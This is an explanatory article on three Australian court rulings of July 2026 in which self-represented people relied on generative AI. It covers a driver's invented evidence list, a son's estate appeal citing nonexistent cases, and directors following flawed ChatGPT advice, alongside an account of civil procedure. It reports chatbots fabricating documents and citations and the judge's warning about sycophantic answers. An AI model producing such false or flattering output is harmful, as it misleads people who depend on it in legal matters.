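# Australian court rulings of July 2026 on people who relied on AI for legal help

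## What were the three rulings, and what must a reader know about Australian courts?

In July 2026, law firms and the legal press reported three Australian rulings about people who had relied on artificial intelligence (AI) for help that a lawyer would ordinarily give. All of these people lost. They had used generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content in response to a user's prompt.

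In *Ba v Sterling Parts Australia Pty Ltd*, a delivery driver sued two companies for unlawful dismissal and relied on an AI-generated list of 38 documents that supposedly proved his case. He handed over only one. The court inferred that the rest did not exist and dismissed the claim without deciding whether it had merit. Capelin, Setter and Torrisi (2026), of the law firm Piper Alderman, describe the case in *Judge issues "cautionary tale about the dangers of befriending Artificial Intelligence"*.

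*Nikolaou v State Trustees Limited* concerned the estate of a man who died in 2005. After failing to persuade a judge to act on a 1990 will that favoured him, the man's son asked Victoria's Court of Appeal for leave to appeal, the permission a party needs before the court will hear an appeal. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Victoria appeal court sees no prospect of success in AI-prepared case*, the court refused and noted that his written argument, apparently prepared with AI, cited non-existent and irrelevant cases.

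The third ruling, *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*, came from the New South Wales (NSW) Supreme Court on 10 July. Two directors of a defence consultancy had asked ChatGPT how to deal with a fellow director. They followed a plan that treated him as an employee, although he was a director and his own company owned a third of the shares. The court found oppression, which in Australian company law means commercially unfair treatment of a shareholder, and ordered a receiver to sell all the shares in the consultancy, as Cole and Cooper of the firm Sladen Legal explain in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*.

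The driver and the son both put AI output before a judge, the driver as evidence and the son as legal argument. The directors took AI advice months before anyone sued. That advice shaped how they treated a colleague, and the court judged that treatment, not the quality of their court papers.

The type of error differs too. A hallucination is AI-generated content that looks real but is false, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. The son's phantom cases were hallucinations, and the court inferred that most of the driver's list was too. Cole and Cooper find a different fault in ChatGPT's plan for the directors, which applied employment law to a dispute that company law governed.

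### Where the three courts sit

Australia has a federal court system and a separate system in each state, with the High Court of Australia above them all. Which court hears a claim depends largely on the law it is brought under. The driver sued under the Fair Work Act 2009, the main federal employment statute, so he went to a federal court. Wills and estates are a state matter. Company law is federal, but state supreme courts may also hear cases under it, which is how the directors' dispute came before a judge in NSW.

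Division 2 of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (FCFCOA) heard the driver's case. Division 2 hears family cases and smaller federal cases, such as employment claims. Appeals from its family judgments go to Division 1 of the same court. In *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)* (2025), for example, three Division 1 judges heard a father's challenge to parenting orders that a Division 2 judge had made. Appeals from its employment judgments go to the Federal Court of Australia. In *Hisense Australia Pty Ltd v Naskovski* (2026), an employer sought permission there to appeal against a finding that it had broken the law by not making a worker's employment contract available on request.

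Few cases get further. *Gogulwar v H.B. Fuller Company Australia Pty Limited* (2026) went through every level of court. A Division 2 judge gave judgment, a Federal Court judge dismissed the appeal, and two judges of the High Court of Australia then refused special leave, which is that court's version of leave to appeal. Their reasons run to three short paragraphs.

Victoria has a Magistrates' Court, a County Court and a Supreme Court. The Court of Appeal is the top level of the Supreme Court and hears appeals from the County Court and from the Supreme Court's own judges. According to the law firm HWL Ebsworth, *O'Connell v Lentelle Pty Ltd* was an appeal from the County Court, where a homeowner had sued her builder in late 2022. The son in *Nikolaou* had lost before an associate judge, a Supreme Court judicial officer who ranks below its trial judges. NSW has a similar structure. A single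 Supreme Court judge decided *Lanmar*, and the NSW Court of Appeal is the next level up.

Whether a ruling binds later judges depends partly on which court made it. Lower courts in Victoria must follow the Court of Appeal, but a Division 2 judgment does not bind other Division 2 judges. Even a higher court's remarks are not binding if its decision did not depend on them, and much of what judges have said about AI so far is of that kind.

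### How a civil case runs without a lawyer

A self-represented litigant is a party who conducts a court case without a lawyer. Chief Justice Debra Mortimer described what that involves in the Federal Court of Australia's *Litigants in Person Practice Note (GPN-LIP)* (2026). A practice note, or practice direction, sets out how people must conduct cases before a court. This one governs only the Federal Court, and Mortimer warns that other courts may work differently, but the basic tasks are the same everywhere. To win, a party must bring evidence that proves the facts, find the law that applies, and argue that this law requires the court to rule in their favour.

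Many cases begin with a statement of claim, in which the person suing (the applicant or plaintiff) sets out the alleged facts and the orders they want. The other side (the respondent or defendant) answers with a defence. A statement of claim is not proof of what it alleges. The driver's statement of claim cited the entries in his document list by reference number throughout, so its weight depended on documents he would eventually have to show.

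A judge then controls the preparation, usually through short hearings that end in orders to file a document or answer a request by a set date. A party who ignores these deadlines may lose the right to continue. A judge can also make a self-executing order, which fixes in advance the consequence of missing a deadline, such as dismissal of the claim.

Evidence can be documents, affidavits (sworn written statements) or oral testimony, which the other side may test by cross-examination. The person suing normally has the burden of proof, so a defendant can win without proving anything if that person's evidence is missing or weak.

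Each side may also inspect what the other relies on. One tool for this is the notice to produce, a formal demand that another party hand over documents. In the Federal Court of Australia, a party may use it for documents that the opponent has mentioned in court papers. Even companies get the details wrong. In that court's *Team Dreegan Pty Ltd v Moss* (2024), the plaintiff served a notice for documents mentioned in its own witnesses' affidavits. The judge set the notice aside and ordered the plaintiff to pay costs at a higher rate than usual.

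After the evidence, the parties present their arguments in written submissions (called a "written case" in the Victorian Court of Appeal) and usually also speak to them at a hearing. They support their arguments with authorities, which are past judgments or statutes cited for a legal proposition. Each authority must exist and must support the proposition it is cited for.

Both can go wrong at once, as they did in the NSW Court of Appeal's *May v Costaras* (2025), a property dispute between former partners. The woman, who had no lawyer, read out submissions she had prepared with AI. Her list of authorities cited numbered paragraphs of a case called *Tate v Ragg*, which does not exist, and most of the genuine cases on the list had little or nothing to do with the dispute. She still won, because her former partner's appeal failed on its merits.

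In its judgment, the court finds the facts, states the law and makes orders. It can end a claim earlier if the claimant disobeys orders or plainly has no case. The driver's claim ended early because the driver disobeyed orders.

The loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, which the Federal Court warns can run to many thousands of dollars. In employment claims, however, section 570 of the Fair Work Act lets a court order costs only in limited circumstances, such as when someone sued without reasonable cause or caused the other side expense by an unreasonable act. The Federal Court had to consider that section in *Wijaya v Matthew Brothers Engineering Pty Ltd* (2026), where the applicant had used the wrong form to start an appeal and had to explain the resulting delay.

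An appeal court looks for error in the first decision rather than holding a second trial, and it is slow to disturb a judge's view of whom to believe. In *May v Costaras* the trial judge had preferred the woman's account of a critical conversation, and the Court of Appeal let that stand because nobody had shown it to be "glaringly improbable". This caution matters for the son in *Nikolaou*, whose evidence the associate judge had rejected. Some appeals need leave (the court's permission), and it is hard for a layperson to know which. The father in *Helmold*, for example, filled in the part of the form about leave although he needed none.

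Judges, registrars and court staff cannot advise a self-represented litigant on whether a claim is worth bringing, how to draft a document or what evidence would help, or give any other legal advice. The other side's lawyer may explain a little about procedure but cannot advise an opponent. The Federal Court can refer a party for legal help but does not have to, and some lawyers and community legal centres offer free or cheap advice.

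A chatbot that answers any question at any hour has an obvious appeal for people without lawyers. Their number is growing, at least in the Federal Court, as Lawyers Weekly reported when Mortimer released the practice note. Their cases also take more of everyone's time. The Federal Court's *Litigants in Person and the Administration of Justice* reports that files in two areas of the court's work, one of them employment, held about three times as much email when a party had no lawyer.

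### Which duties bind everyone, and which bind only lawyers

Parties must not mislead the court or their opponents. In *May v Costaras*, Chief Justice Andrew Bell took this rule from a 1990s English case and applied it to people with and without lawyers. The judges in *Helmold* repeated the rule and treated the father's fictitious citations as a breach. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice Direction* on AI, issued on 29 May 2026, calls it a "fundamental duty" and makes everyone responsible for the documents they file, regardless of who or what drafted them.

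A party also needs a proper basis for a claim, though courts word this requirement differently. The Federal Court tells self-represented litigants to sue only if they have facts and law to support them. It treats a case without a proper claim as an abuse of process, which means using court procedure in a way that is seriously unfair or brings the administration of justice into disrepute. The term covers much more than baseless claims. Barry Nilsson's *A step too far?* (2026) describes a Victorian plaintiff whose case had already gone to the High Court on one set of arguments. When he returned with a new argument about the meaning of his settlement deeds, the Supreme Court held that this was also an abuse of process.

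Victoria has written these duties into its Civil Procedure Act 2010. Parties and lawyers must act honestly, have a proper basis for each claim or defence on the material available to them, and disclose the existence of critical documents. Each party must personally certify that they have read and understood these obligations, according to the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *Is the behaviour of civil litigants regulated in Victorian Courts?* (2020). A court may order a party who breaches them to pay the other side's costs or compensate it for loss, and may bar that party from taking further steps in the case. The Act applies to the son's case but not the driver's, because it does not extend to federal courts (*The Civil Procedure Act's overarching obligation to keep costs proportionate*, 2017).

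Lawyers also have professional duties, including duties to the court that a chatbot does not have. They must be competent, keep clients' information confidential and put their duty to the court ahead of the client's wishes. They must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, as Bell (2024) reminded the profession in *Truth Decay*. A lawyer who breaks these rules can lose the right to practise. Self-represented litigants face no such sanction. In *May v Costaras*, Bell accepted that they may not know a court's practice note on AI exists, but he did not treat that as an excuse. Courts expect people to learn the rules for each step they take, unless those rules are unusually hard to find or understand.

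All these duties concern conduct in litigation. The Victorian obligations, for example, do not cover claims made before a case begins. When the Lanmar directors consulted ChatGPT, there was no court to mislead and no claim that needed a proper basis. They were instead bound by company law, which imposes duties that directors owe their company and prohibits oppressing a fellow shareholder.

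## Why was the delivery driver's claim dismissed without a decision on its merits?

Weiman Ba worked as a delivery driver for Sterling Parts from November 2021 until 29 September 2025, according to Dundas Lawyers' *AI evidence misleading Court*. The business treated him as an independent contractor, someone who runs their own business and sells services to a client. Ba argued that he was an employee of either Sterling Parts Australia Pty Ltd or Sterling Parts (Melbourne) Pty Ltd. He therefore claimed underpaid wages, annual leave and superannuation, the retirement contributions that employers must make.

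He also claimed that the companies had ended his work unlawfully. Australasian Lawyer's *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim of man who put ‘blind faith’* reports that he alleged they had cut off the access he needed to do his job after he raised concerns about his conditions, classification and entitlements. Section 340(1) of the Fair Work Act prohibits "adverse action" against people because they have a workplace right, have used one or propose to use one. Dismissing an employee is adverse action, and an employer who breaches the section can face a civil penalty.

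A judge deciding this part of the case on its merits would probably have first considered whether Ba was an employee. The Fair Work Commission, the federal employment tribunal, addressed that question first in *Kunal Balhara v EZYDental Australia Pty LTD* (2025). It found that the applicant was an employee and let his application go ahead.

Ba would then have had to show that he had exercised, or proposed to exercise, a workplace right. In August 2026, the court that heard his case rejected a marketing executive's claim at this stage. She had lost her job three days after emailing about her leave and an error in her tax records. The court held that she had not exercised a workplace right by sending the email, so her employer did not have to prove why it dismissed her, according to HRD's *Court rules worker's ATO email did not exercise a workplace right*.

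A worker who gets past that stage is in a stronger position, because the employer must then prove its reason. The employer may still win. In a case between a Ms Boyd and the company Roadworx, which later went to the Federal Court of Australia, the first judge accepted that Boyd had exercised a workplace right but found that Roadworx had dismissed her for unrelated reasons. Still, the rule could have helped Ba. If he had established the rest of his claim, the companies would have had to prove why they ended his work, so he did not need a document showing their reasons.

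### A claim built on 38 documents

Ba, who had no lawyer, filed four documents with the court on 2 February 2026. One was a "Schedule of Documents", which the judgment calls the Evidence List. Its 38 entries, numbered EV-001 to EV-038, each named a document that supposedly proved a "Key Point" of his case. Ba cited these numbers throughout his statement of claim.

EV-014, for example, was a "Vehicle & Operating Cost Policy", EV-028 was "Daily delivery schedules" and EV-033 was a "Three-Tier Management Structure". According to Dundas Lawyers, Ba used such entries to support his allegations that the companies controlled his work and that he depended on them economically, both of which would suggest he was an employee.

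The statement of claim relies on EV-014, a document nobody has seen. Who pays for a driver's vehicle helps to show whether the driver is running a business or working in someone else's. A written company policy on the subject would be good evidence, probably better than the driver's memory. But a number and a title don't show what the policy provides, who wrote it, or whether it applied to people engaged as contractors, so the allegation that cites EV-014 has less support than it appears to have.

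The companies had to respond to these allegations in their defence. A court may rule that a party has admitted any allegation it fails to deny, and the companies could not sensibly admit or deny what a policy provided without reading it. They could search their own files for a document with that title, but if they found nothing, they still would not know what Ba meant. Capelin and colleagues advise employers in this position to ask for the documents before filing a defence.

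### From the first request to the last deadline

In Division 2, the parties do not automatically have to disclose relevant documents to each other, a process called discovery. A judge or registrar must first declare that discovery is appropriate in the interests of the administration of justice, according to the explanatory statement to the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *General Federal Law Rules 2025* (2025). Parties may also hand over documents voluntarily, and the companies asked Ba in writing to do so.

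In one of these letters, the second company's solicitor, a Mr Tang, reminded Ba that he had described his chatbot to Sterling Parts as his "industry expert" before the case began. Tang referred him to the court's guidance on responsible use of AI and warned that Ba might face an application for costs if he went on misusing chatbots, including by having one generate evidence.

Ba replied to the requests with "summaries" of the documents or attached the list again. According to the judge, this obstruction began on 30 March. *AI won't prove an unfair dismissal* (McNamara, 2026) quotes her finding that it continued after a registrar, a court officer who handles procedural matters, had given him clear directions. Ba might have distrusted a warning from his opponent's solicitor, but he had less reason to ignore the registrar.

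The companies also served a notice to produce, again without success. They then asked the court to order Ba to produce each document and to dismiss his claim if he did not. After hearing both sides, the court made a self-executing order on 17 June, with a deadline of 24 June.

Under the order, Ba could either produce copies of the documents or explain whether any of them were beyond his control. The second option was fair, because a former driver may well have seen a company policy without keeping a copy. Ba could have used that option to say that the companies held EV-014 and he did not.

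Instead Ba sent the court a "Submission Letter" that mentioned some photographs and an email. He did not supply the photographs. The email was genuine, but the second company already had it, having sent it to end his work. McNamara reports that Ba produced none of the 38 documents, while Capelin and colleagues and Dundas Lawyers count the email as one of them, so at least 37 were missing. Ba suggested that he had not understood what the court wanted, and the judge called this disingenuous.

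Judge Catherine Symons dismissed the claim between the 24 June deadline and 30 July, when Capelin and colleagues published their account of the ruling. Dundas Lawyers date the judgment to 17 June, but that is the date of the order, and the firm's own article describes what Ba did after it. The article also wrongly states that the companies had breached section 340(1). The judge wrote that Ba would not get a ruling on whether his case had merit, and McNamara confirms that the court did not need to decide whether either company had broken the law.

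### How the judge reasoned

Judge Symons inferred that "an AI tool of some description" had generated the Evidence List. Several facts support her conclusion, including that Ba had earlier praised his "industry expert" and that he produced almost nothing on the list. His answer when the court raised the possibility that he was using generative AI also supports it. Swaab's *More AI slop in the Fair Work jurisdiction the fight back* quotes him as saying "all of the decisions are made by myself". That may have been true, but it did not explain how he had prepared his documents, which was what the court wanted to know.

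The judge inferred that the documents either did not exist, or did not match their descriptions and could not be identified. Ba may therefore have had real documents behind a few entries. As a delivery driver, he might well have kept some delivery schedules, for instance, even if they were not the ones that EV-028 described. The judge did not have to work out which documents were real, because Ba had already had his chance to do that.

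She considered the list misleading and traced the problems in the case to its filing. According to Dundas Lawyers' summary of her reasons, Ba had in effect denied the companies procedural fairness, which includes the right to know the case against them and to answer it. The companies could not test documents they had never seen, and every further request took up their time and added to their legal fees.

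The judge also thought that relying on such a list could damage the court's authority and reputation. Capelin and colleagues quote her as saying that Ba's continued reliance on it "arguably gave rise to an abuse of process". Dundas Lawyers leave out "arguably" and report a definite finding. The word matters because a court can end a case for abuse of process alone, and Judge Symons did not need to go that far.

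She was similarly careful about contempt of court, which is conduct that defies a court or interferes with the administration of justice. Judges can punish it with fines or imprisonment. She said Ba had come close to contempt. The court's rules expressly preserve its power to punish contempt even when a party has also missed a deadline, but she did not use that power.

Judge Symons instead used a more ordinary power, which Dundas Lawyers identify as rule 5.07(a) of the court's general federal law rules. Rule 5.07 deals with self-executing orders, not AI, and is the same as a Federal Court rule. It came into force on 1 September 2025, five months before Ba filed his claim. The judge wrote that she had "little hesitation" in granting the companies' application.

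### The chatbot as legal adviser

Judge Symons began her judgment by calling the case a cautionary tale about befriending chatbots that pose as legal advisers. She also recognised that AI appeals to people without lawyers, especially those who, like Ba, do not have English as their first language. She accepted that responsible use of AI can make courts more efficient and easier to use.

Swaab reproduces her examples of how a person might use AI, which include organising existing material, summarising information from other sources, and getting a starting point on the law, such as whether a time limit applies to a particular claim. She said that for this last use, the person must be able to check the information independently.

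The judge objected to treating a chatbot as a lawyer. A chatbot has no practising certificate, and no Australian jurisdiction authorises it to give legal advice. It has no duty to the court or to act in the user's best interests. The judge added that whatever tool Ba used produced its output without regard to whether it was true, and she warned of sycophancy, the tendency of large language models to produce answers that please the user rather than true ones.

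The absence of a lawyer's duties helps explain why Ba lost. A lawyer drafting this statement of claim should have asked to see EV-014 before citing it, to be sure that the allegation had a proper basis. Once Ba relied on a chatbot instead, only he could make that check. The missing certificate explains little by comparison, because a friend with no legal training could have told him not to list documents he did not have.

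The judge's comments on sycophancy were about language models in general. Her conclusion about the Evidence List depended on the missing documents, not on whether a chatbot had flattered Ba.

Her examples of good uses suggest that the list could have served as a checklist of documents to look for. That would have been harmless and perhaps useful. A chatbot asked how to prove that a driver was an employee might well suggest items like those on Ba's list, such as a policy on vehicle costs, delivery schedules and a chart of who managed whom. It is only a guess that the Evidence List began this way. Ba's mistake was to file it as a list of documents that he had and could rely on.

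### Would a hand-written list have fared the same?

Ba's claim was dismissed because he did not comply with the order of 17 June. It would almost certainly have failed even if he had listed the 38 imaginary documents by hand, without AI, because the companies would still have asked for them and the court could have made the same order. If he had used a chatbot to prepare the list but then handed over 38 real documents, he would have complied and the case would have continued.

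Courts make such orders in cases where AI plays no apparent part. On 16 June, the day before the order against Ba, Justice Stellios made self-executing orders in the Federal Court of Australia case *Meshram v Bing Lee Electrics Pty Ltd* (2026). The appellant had ignored an order to either have a psychologist assess their legal capacity to take part in the case or appoint a representative. Under the new orders, three proceedings would end unless the appellant took the necessary steps.

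The law firm Sprintlaw describes a Federal Court case in which other applicants agreed to a timetable, failed to give discovery of documents as ordered, and then faced an application to dismiss their claim. The court had to decide whether they were in default and, if so, whether to end the case, rather than whether they had an arguable grievance.

Defendants face the same risk. In an older case, a Mr Lee and his company repeatedly failed to disclose documents, and at one point demanded $3,000 before they would allow an inspection. A federal magistrate in the court that later became Division 2 struck out their defence, and the court gave judgment against them the next day. Page Provan's *Refusal to comply with disclosure orders resulted in default order* reports that they appealed, arguing that they should not owe a substantial sum without a trial of the issues.

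Ba might have fared worse if he had written the list by hand, because he would have known that any documents he invented were false. Someone who copies a list from a chatbot may at first believe the documents are real. That excuse was weak here because Ba could check whether he had a document by looking for it, whereas a layperson may not know how to check whether a court case exists. From 30 March he had about twelve weeks to look, and to tell the court if he found nothing.

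Still, AI probably contributed a lot to his loss. Few people would invent 38 workplace documents, give each a reference number and match each to a legal point, but a chatbot can do it in seconds, and the result looks like a careful lawyer's work. Without one, Ba would more likely have filed a shorter claim based on his memory and the few records he had. That claim might have been weak, but the companies could have answered it and a judge could have decided it.

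The court's practice direction on AI had much less to do with the outcome. The court issued it on 29 May, almost four months after Ba filed the list, so he could not have breached it by filing. But he was still relying on the list in June, and the judge saw no evidence that he had checked that the documents were authentic, as the direction requires. Swaab also mentions the court's suspicion that Ba had failed to disclose his use of AI. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia requires most people to disclose it only when asked, and when the court asked Ba, he said he made all the decisions himself.

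Dismissal was a harsh result but not a surprising one. The judge might have been able to disregard the list and let Ba continue with his own testimony and the email, since the practice direction mentions disregarding material as one possible response to misuse of AI. But Ba would have had to rewrite his statement of claim, which cited the list throughout, and the companies had already spent months trying to find out what his case was. The judge also found that Ba had doubled down instead of dealing with the missing documents.

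Ba may also have exposed himself to a costs order under the exception in section 570 for unreasonable acts. Swaab argues that producing supposed evidence with AI, and then being less than candid about it, clearly qualifies. The argument is strong, but mainly because of the false evidence and the lack of candour, which would be just as unreasonable if Ba had written the list himself.

Both companies denied that the claim had merit, for different reasons, and the judge did not decide whether they were right. She said it would be unsatisfactory if misuse of AI led to a good or arguable claim being "thrown on the proverbial scrap heap".

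Wayan Buschman, another employment applicant who relied on AI, did at least get an answer to her dismissal claim against Good to Great Schools Australia in the Fair Work Commission. Swaab quotes the tribunal's reasons. Buschman certified that she had checked the AI's work carefully, but she had read only the case extracts it gave her. Deputy President Dobson found that the American platform Upwork had engaged her, which put her claim outside the Fair Work Act. AI had given Buschman false hope about a claim that the tribunal had no power to hear. The court could have heard Ba's claim, which might have succeeded.

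## Did AI lose the estate appeal?

In *Nikolaou v State Trustees Limited*, unlike in Ba's case, a judge considered the evidence and rejected it. The son had already lost on the facts when he apparently used AI to prepare a written argument asking the Court of Appeal for leave to challenge that decision.

### Eighteen years without a will

The father died on 22 August 2005, leaving a wife and three children. The son was the second child. In 2009 the wife obtained letters of administration (a court's authority to manage an estate) on the basis that her husband had died intestate, meaning without a valid will. Legislation sets who inherits in such cases and how much.

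She kept the role until January 2022, when the court replaced her with the son because of her age, declining health and serious cognitive impairment. On 22 December 2023 the court replaced him with State Trustees, a Victorian government-owned company that administers estates. Australasian Lawyer reports that by then the family and the courts had treated the father as having died without a will for more than 18 years, although nobody had finished distributing the estate.

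Less than three months later, on 19 March 2024, the son asked the court to revoke the letters of administration. He relied on a copy of a will dated 12 October 1990, which would have given him much more than intestacy would. The will named the eldest child as executor, so the son would not have regained control of the estate. An associate judge dismissed his application on 10 October 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused leave to appeal in mid-2026.

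### What courts presume about a missing will

The son had only a copy of the will. The original matters, according to Avant's *Can a copy of a lost Will be used*, because it helps to prove that the will-maker signed it before witnesses and never replaced it. But a court can accept a copy, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Queensland Supreme Court grants probate despite lost will*, if the person relying on it shows that there was a will and that it revoked all earlier wills, provides evidence of its terms and of its execution (signing and witnessing), and overcomes the presumption that the will-maker destroyed it.

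The son established nearly all of this. Both sides agreed that the 1990 will had existed, that the father had executed it properly and that it revoked his earlier wills. The associate judge found that the copy was a true one, based on evidence from the solicitor who prepared the will. Only the presumption remained in dispute.

When the will-maker last had the original will and nobody can find it after the death, courts presume that the will-maker destroyed it in order to revoke it. This is called the presumption of destruction, or the presumption of revocation. It rests on the reasoning that most people keep a will somewhere safe and can tear it up without telling anyone if they change their mind. The searches for the will must be thorough. Piper Alderman's *Deceased estate dilemma* suggests looking through the deceased's property and papers, asking former solicitors, accountants and banks,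 and advertising in the public notices.

In a dispute over a missing 1993 will, published by Queensland Judgments, the party who said that the deceased had revoked the will first had to trace it into his possession. Only then did the other party have to rebut the presumption that he had destroyed it to revoke it. The ordinary civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, applies, so it is enough to show that the will-maker probably did not destroy the will to revoke it.

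Who held the original will can decide the case. Australasian Lawyer's *Queensland Supreme Court admits to probate copy of will lost* describes *Re Wan*, a 2025 case in which the court accepted a photocopy. The lawyer had kept the original and sent his client a copy, so the client could hardly have destroyed the original. In *Nikolaou*, the drafting solicitor's evidence proved the son's copy, but it also led the associate judge to find that the father had custody of the will, which raised the presumption that he had destroyed it to revoke it.

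### What kind of evidence rebuts it

Successful cases tend to depend on ordinary details of how someone lived. QLD Estate Lawyers' *Will missing amongst office clutter* describes a case in which the judge accepted a woman's 2014 will even though it had disappeared. Photographs of her home and office showed unfiled papers and important items out of place, which made accidental loss more likely than destruction. She had also kept the originals of four earlier wills, even after revoking them. She marked up changes in 2019 but showed no firm intention to revoke the will in the nearly four years before her death.

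The English case *Packer v Packer* had the opposite outcome, as Guildhall Chambers' *The case of the missing wills* (2025) explains. The deceased had been reluctant to make a will or pay solicitors, and he regarded the document they gave him as incomplete. His family had searched thoroughly, and the judge had heard how he kept his important documents, so it was unlikely that the will had simply been lost. Even without the presumption, the judge would have found that he destroyed it.

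### The son's explanation

The son's main claim was that a solicitor who had acted for his mother destroyed the will in 2009. If true, this would have fully rebutted the presumption, because his father died in 2005 and so could not have destroyed a will that still existed in 2009, and nobody can revoke a will after its maker has died. The son did not argue that his father had mislaid the will.

But the associate judge did not believe the son. He preferred the evidence of a solicitor who had acted for the mother in a few matters, and the Court of Appeal thought the judge's explanation clear and compelling. The court then read the evidence and found many reasons of its own to disbelieve the son.

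One was that the son said he had searched for the will in 2014 and 2015. People do not usually look for a document that they believe someone destroyed five years earlier. He might have explained the contradiction by showing that he learned of the destruction only after 2015, but Australasian Lawyer mentions no such explanation. The failed searches did not otherwise help him, because they tended to confirm that the will was missing, which is where the presumption starts.

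The court also asked why he had accepted appointment as administrator in 2022 if he had known about the will all along. His mother had administered the estate before him on the basis that there was no will, and he stood to gain a good deal by producing one. He gave no explanation. A family might leave a will alone for years to keep the peace with a surviving parent, but he would have had to say that this had happened and prove it.

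The drafting solicitor could not supply the missing evidence. The Court of Appeal pointed out that his evidence had no bearing on the important issue, which was what happened to the will after it left his office.

### What an applicant for leave must show

Until November 2014 a party could appeal a final civil judgment to the Victorian Court of Appeal without permission. Charnley (2015) explains in *An appealing change* that Parliament changed this partly because hearing hopeless appeals in full wasted the court's time and the parties' money. Most civil appeals now need permission, called leave, and under section 14C of the Supreme Court Act 1986 the court may grant it only if the appeal has "a real prospect of success".

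An applicant can meet this test without showing that the appeal will probably succeed. In *Kennedy v Shire of Campaspe* (2015), the court held that a real prospect is one that is not fanciful, though it conceded that no bright line separates real prospects from fanciful ones. Kennedy had tripped on a pavement and lost her claim because of a statutory defence, although the trial judge thought she had an arguable case in negligence. She got leave to appeal and later won.

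The court can refuse leave even to an applicant who passes the test if letting the decision stand would cause no substantial injustice, for example when the dispute is about a procedural order. It always refuses leave to an applicant who fails the test, even if the case raises a question of public importance.

The Court of Appeal found that the son's proposed appeal had no prospects of success. It also applied section 14D(3), which limits an applicant's right to an oral hearing. One or more judges can decide an application for leave on the papers, without a hearing, and an applicant who loses can normally ask for an oral hearing before at least two judges, who may set the refusal aside. Under section 14D(3), the applicant can't do this if the court finds the application "totally without merit". The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Revised Instruction to the Profession and Litigants* (2014) states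 that the decision on the papers is then final. Since a "totally without merit" finding matters only when there has been no hearing, the court probably decided the son's application on the papers.

The Court of Appeal in England held in *Grace, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State* (2014) that the same phrase means "bound to fail" and is not confined to abusive claims. Victorian judges may not read it exactly the same way, but they do use it against ordinary losing litigants. Law Library Victoria's *Victorian Supreme Court judgments*, for example, summarises a case about a tenant who wanted to contest an order to pay compensation for unpaid rent. So the finding against the son means that the court did not think his case came close to succeeding, but it does not imply that he acted in bad faith.

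He could still try the High Court, though his chances would be poor. Australasian Lawyer's *High Court justice denies leave in case alleging unfavourable treatment of employee* describes the case of a man who did so after a Victorian appeal judge turned him away under section 14D(3) in October 2025.

### What was wrong with the written case

An applicant for leave must file a written case of no more than ten pages. Under the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Practice Note SC CA 3 Civil applications and appeals* (2026), the written case is meant to let the court quickly grasp the facts, issues and arguments. Anyone who challenges a finding on the evidence must identify the error, state the finding the judge should have made, explain why the judge was wrong and point to the supporting evidence. A general complaint is not enough, such as "the judgment is against the evidence and the weight of the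 evidence", an example given in the court's 2014 instruction.

The son therefore had to explain why the associate judge should have found that the will still existed when his father died, and identify the evidence that showed it. The Court of Appeal said his written case did not persuasively address the real issues. It also referred several times to authorities that did not exist or were irrelevant.

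The practice note also requires a page or paragraph reference for every authority. A litigant who opens each case to find the right paragraph will soon discover which cases don't exist. But a chatbot can invent the paragraph numbers too, as the list of authorities in *May v Costaras* showed, so a complete list doesn't establish that the cases are real unless someone has opened them.

The court accepted that litigants can use AI to help prepare written submissions, but said they should understand that the output may be wrong, biased or misleading. They are responsible for checking that their documents are accurate and relevant. Checking only whether each case existed would have caught the nonexistent cases but not the irrelevant ones.

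The court added that litigants should not rely on AI to produce a document that persuasively addresses the real issues in a case. This goes further than a warning about false citations and is the most debatable of the court's remarks. A capable model given the associate judge's reasons and the transcript might well identify the real issue, which was not obscure in this case. But the remark is sound advice for a layperson, because someone who cannot identify the issue also cannot tell whether the AI has identified it.

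The decision did not depend on any of these remarks, so none is binding. The Supreme Court's practice note on AI probably came too late to help the son. *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reported it on 20 May, and the son would normally have had 42 days from the October 2025 ruling to file his written case. Lawyers had made the same mistake before him. *AI in Court* (Maddocks, 2026) describes *Re Walker*, another Victorian dispute over a will, in which a solicitor did so.

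### Could a better argument have won?

Citing real and relevant cases would have helped the son little, because the two sides were not disputing the law. He needed facts about what had happened to the lost will, which other cases could not provide.

A good lawyer would have looked for another way around the presumption, such as arguing, as in *Re Wan*, that the father never had the original. But the drafting solicitor's evidence was against this argument, and the son could hardly attack the witness who had proved his copy.

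Accidental loss looks more promising. The father lived for almost 15 years after making the will, long enough to mislay it. The searches of 2014 and 2015 badly damaged the son's account but would have been reasonably consistent with accidental loss, although *Packer* shows that a thorough search can also make loss seem less likely. Evidence that the father was careless with papers, or still spoke of the will in his last years, would have helped, but Australasian Lawyer mentions none.

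The son had blamed a solicitor for destroying the will, and it was late to change his case on appeal. An appeal is not a second trial, so he would have needed a separate application, with a sworn statement, to introduce fresh evidence. Otherwise he could only challenge the associate judge's view of whom to believe, which appeal courts seldom overturn.

A better argument would therefore almost certainly have failed too. The son might have succeeded with better evidence, but he needed it before October 2025. After that, a lawyer's most useful advice would probably have been not to apply. Nobody has reported whether a chatbot encouraged him to go on, but if one did, that encouragement harmed him more than the invented cases did.

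A poor written case can cause a good appeal to fail, especially when judges decide without an oral hearing and a muddled argument hides a real point. That risk was small here because the Court of Appeal looked beyond the son's document, reviewed the evidence itself and agreed with the associate judge.

The written case may still have lost the son the chance to ask to argue in person before two or more judges. If it had made even one arguable point about the evidence, the court might have refused leave without finding the application totally without merit, and he could then have made that request. He would have had to explain to the judges why he spent 2014 and 2015 looking for a will that he said a solicitor had destroyed in 2009.

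## How did ChatGPT misread the dispute between company directors?

*In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)* concerned a dispute between company directors, and Justice Ashley Black of the NSW Supreme Court considered ChatGPT's plan as part of the history of that dispute. The case was not prepared with AI, and he did not have to decide whether anyone had misled a court with the plan.

### Three equal owners

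Lanmar, a Canberra firm founded in 2020, provides engineering and consulting services, mainly to the Department of Defence. It had about 40 employees and three directors: Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor. Each director controlled a company that owned a third of Lanmar's shares. Landes's company, WLLHLL Holdings, was the plaintiff, so some commentators call the case *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*.

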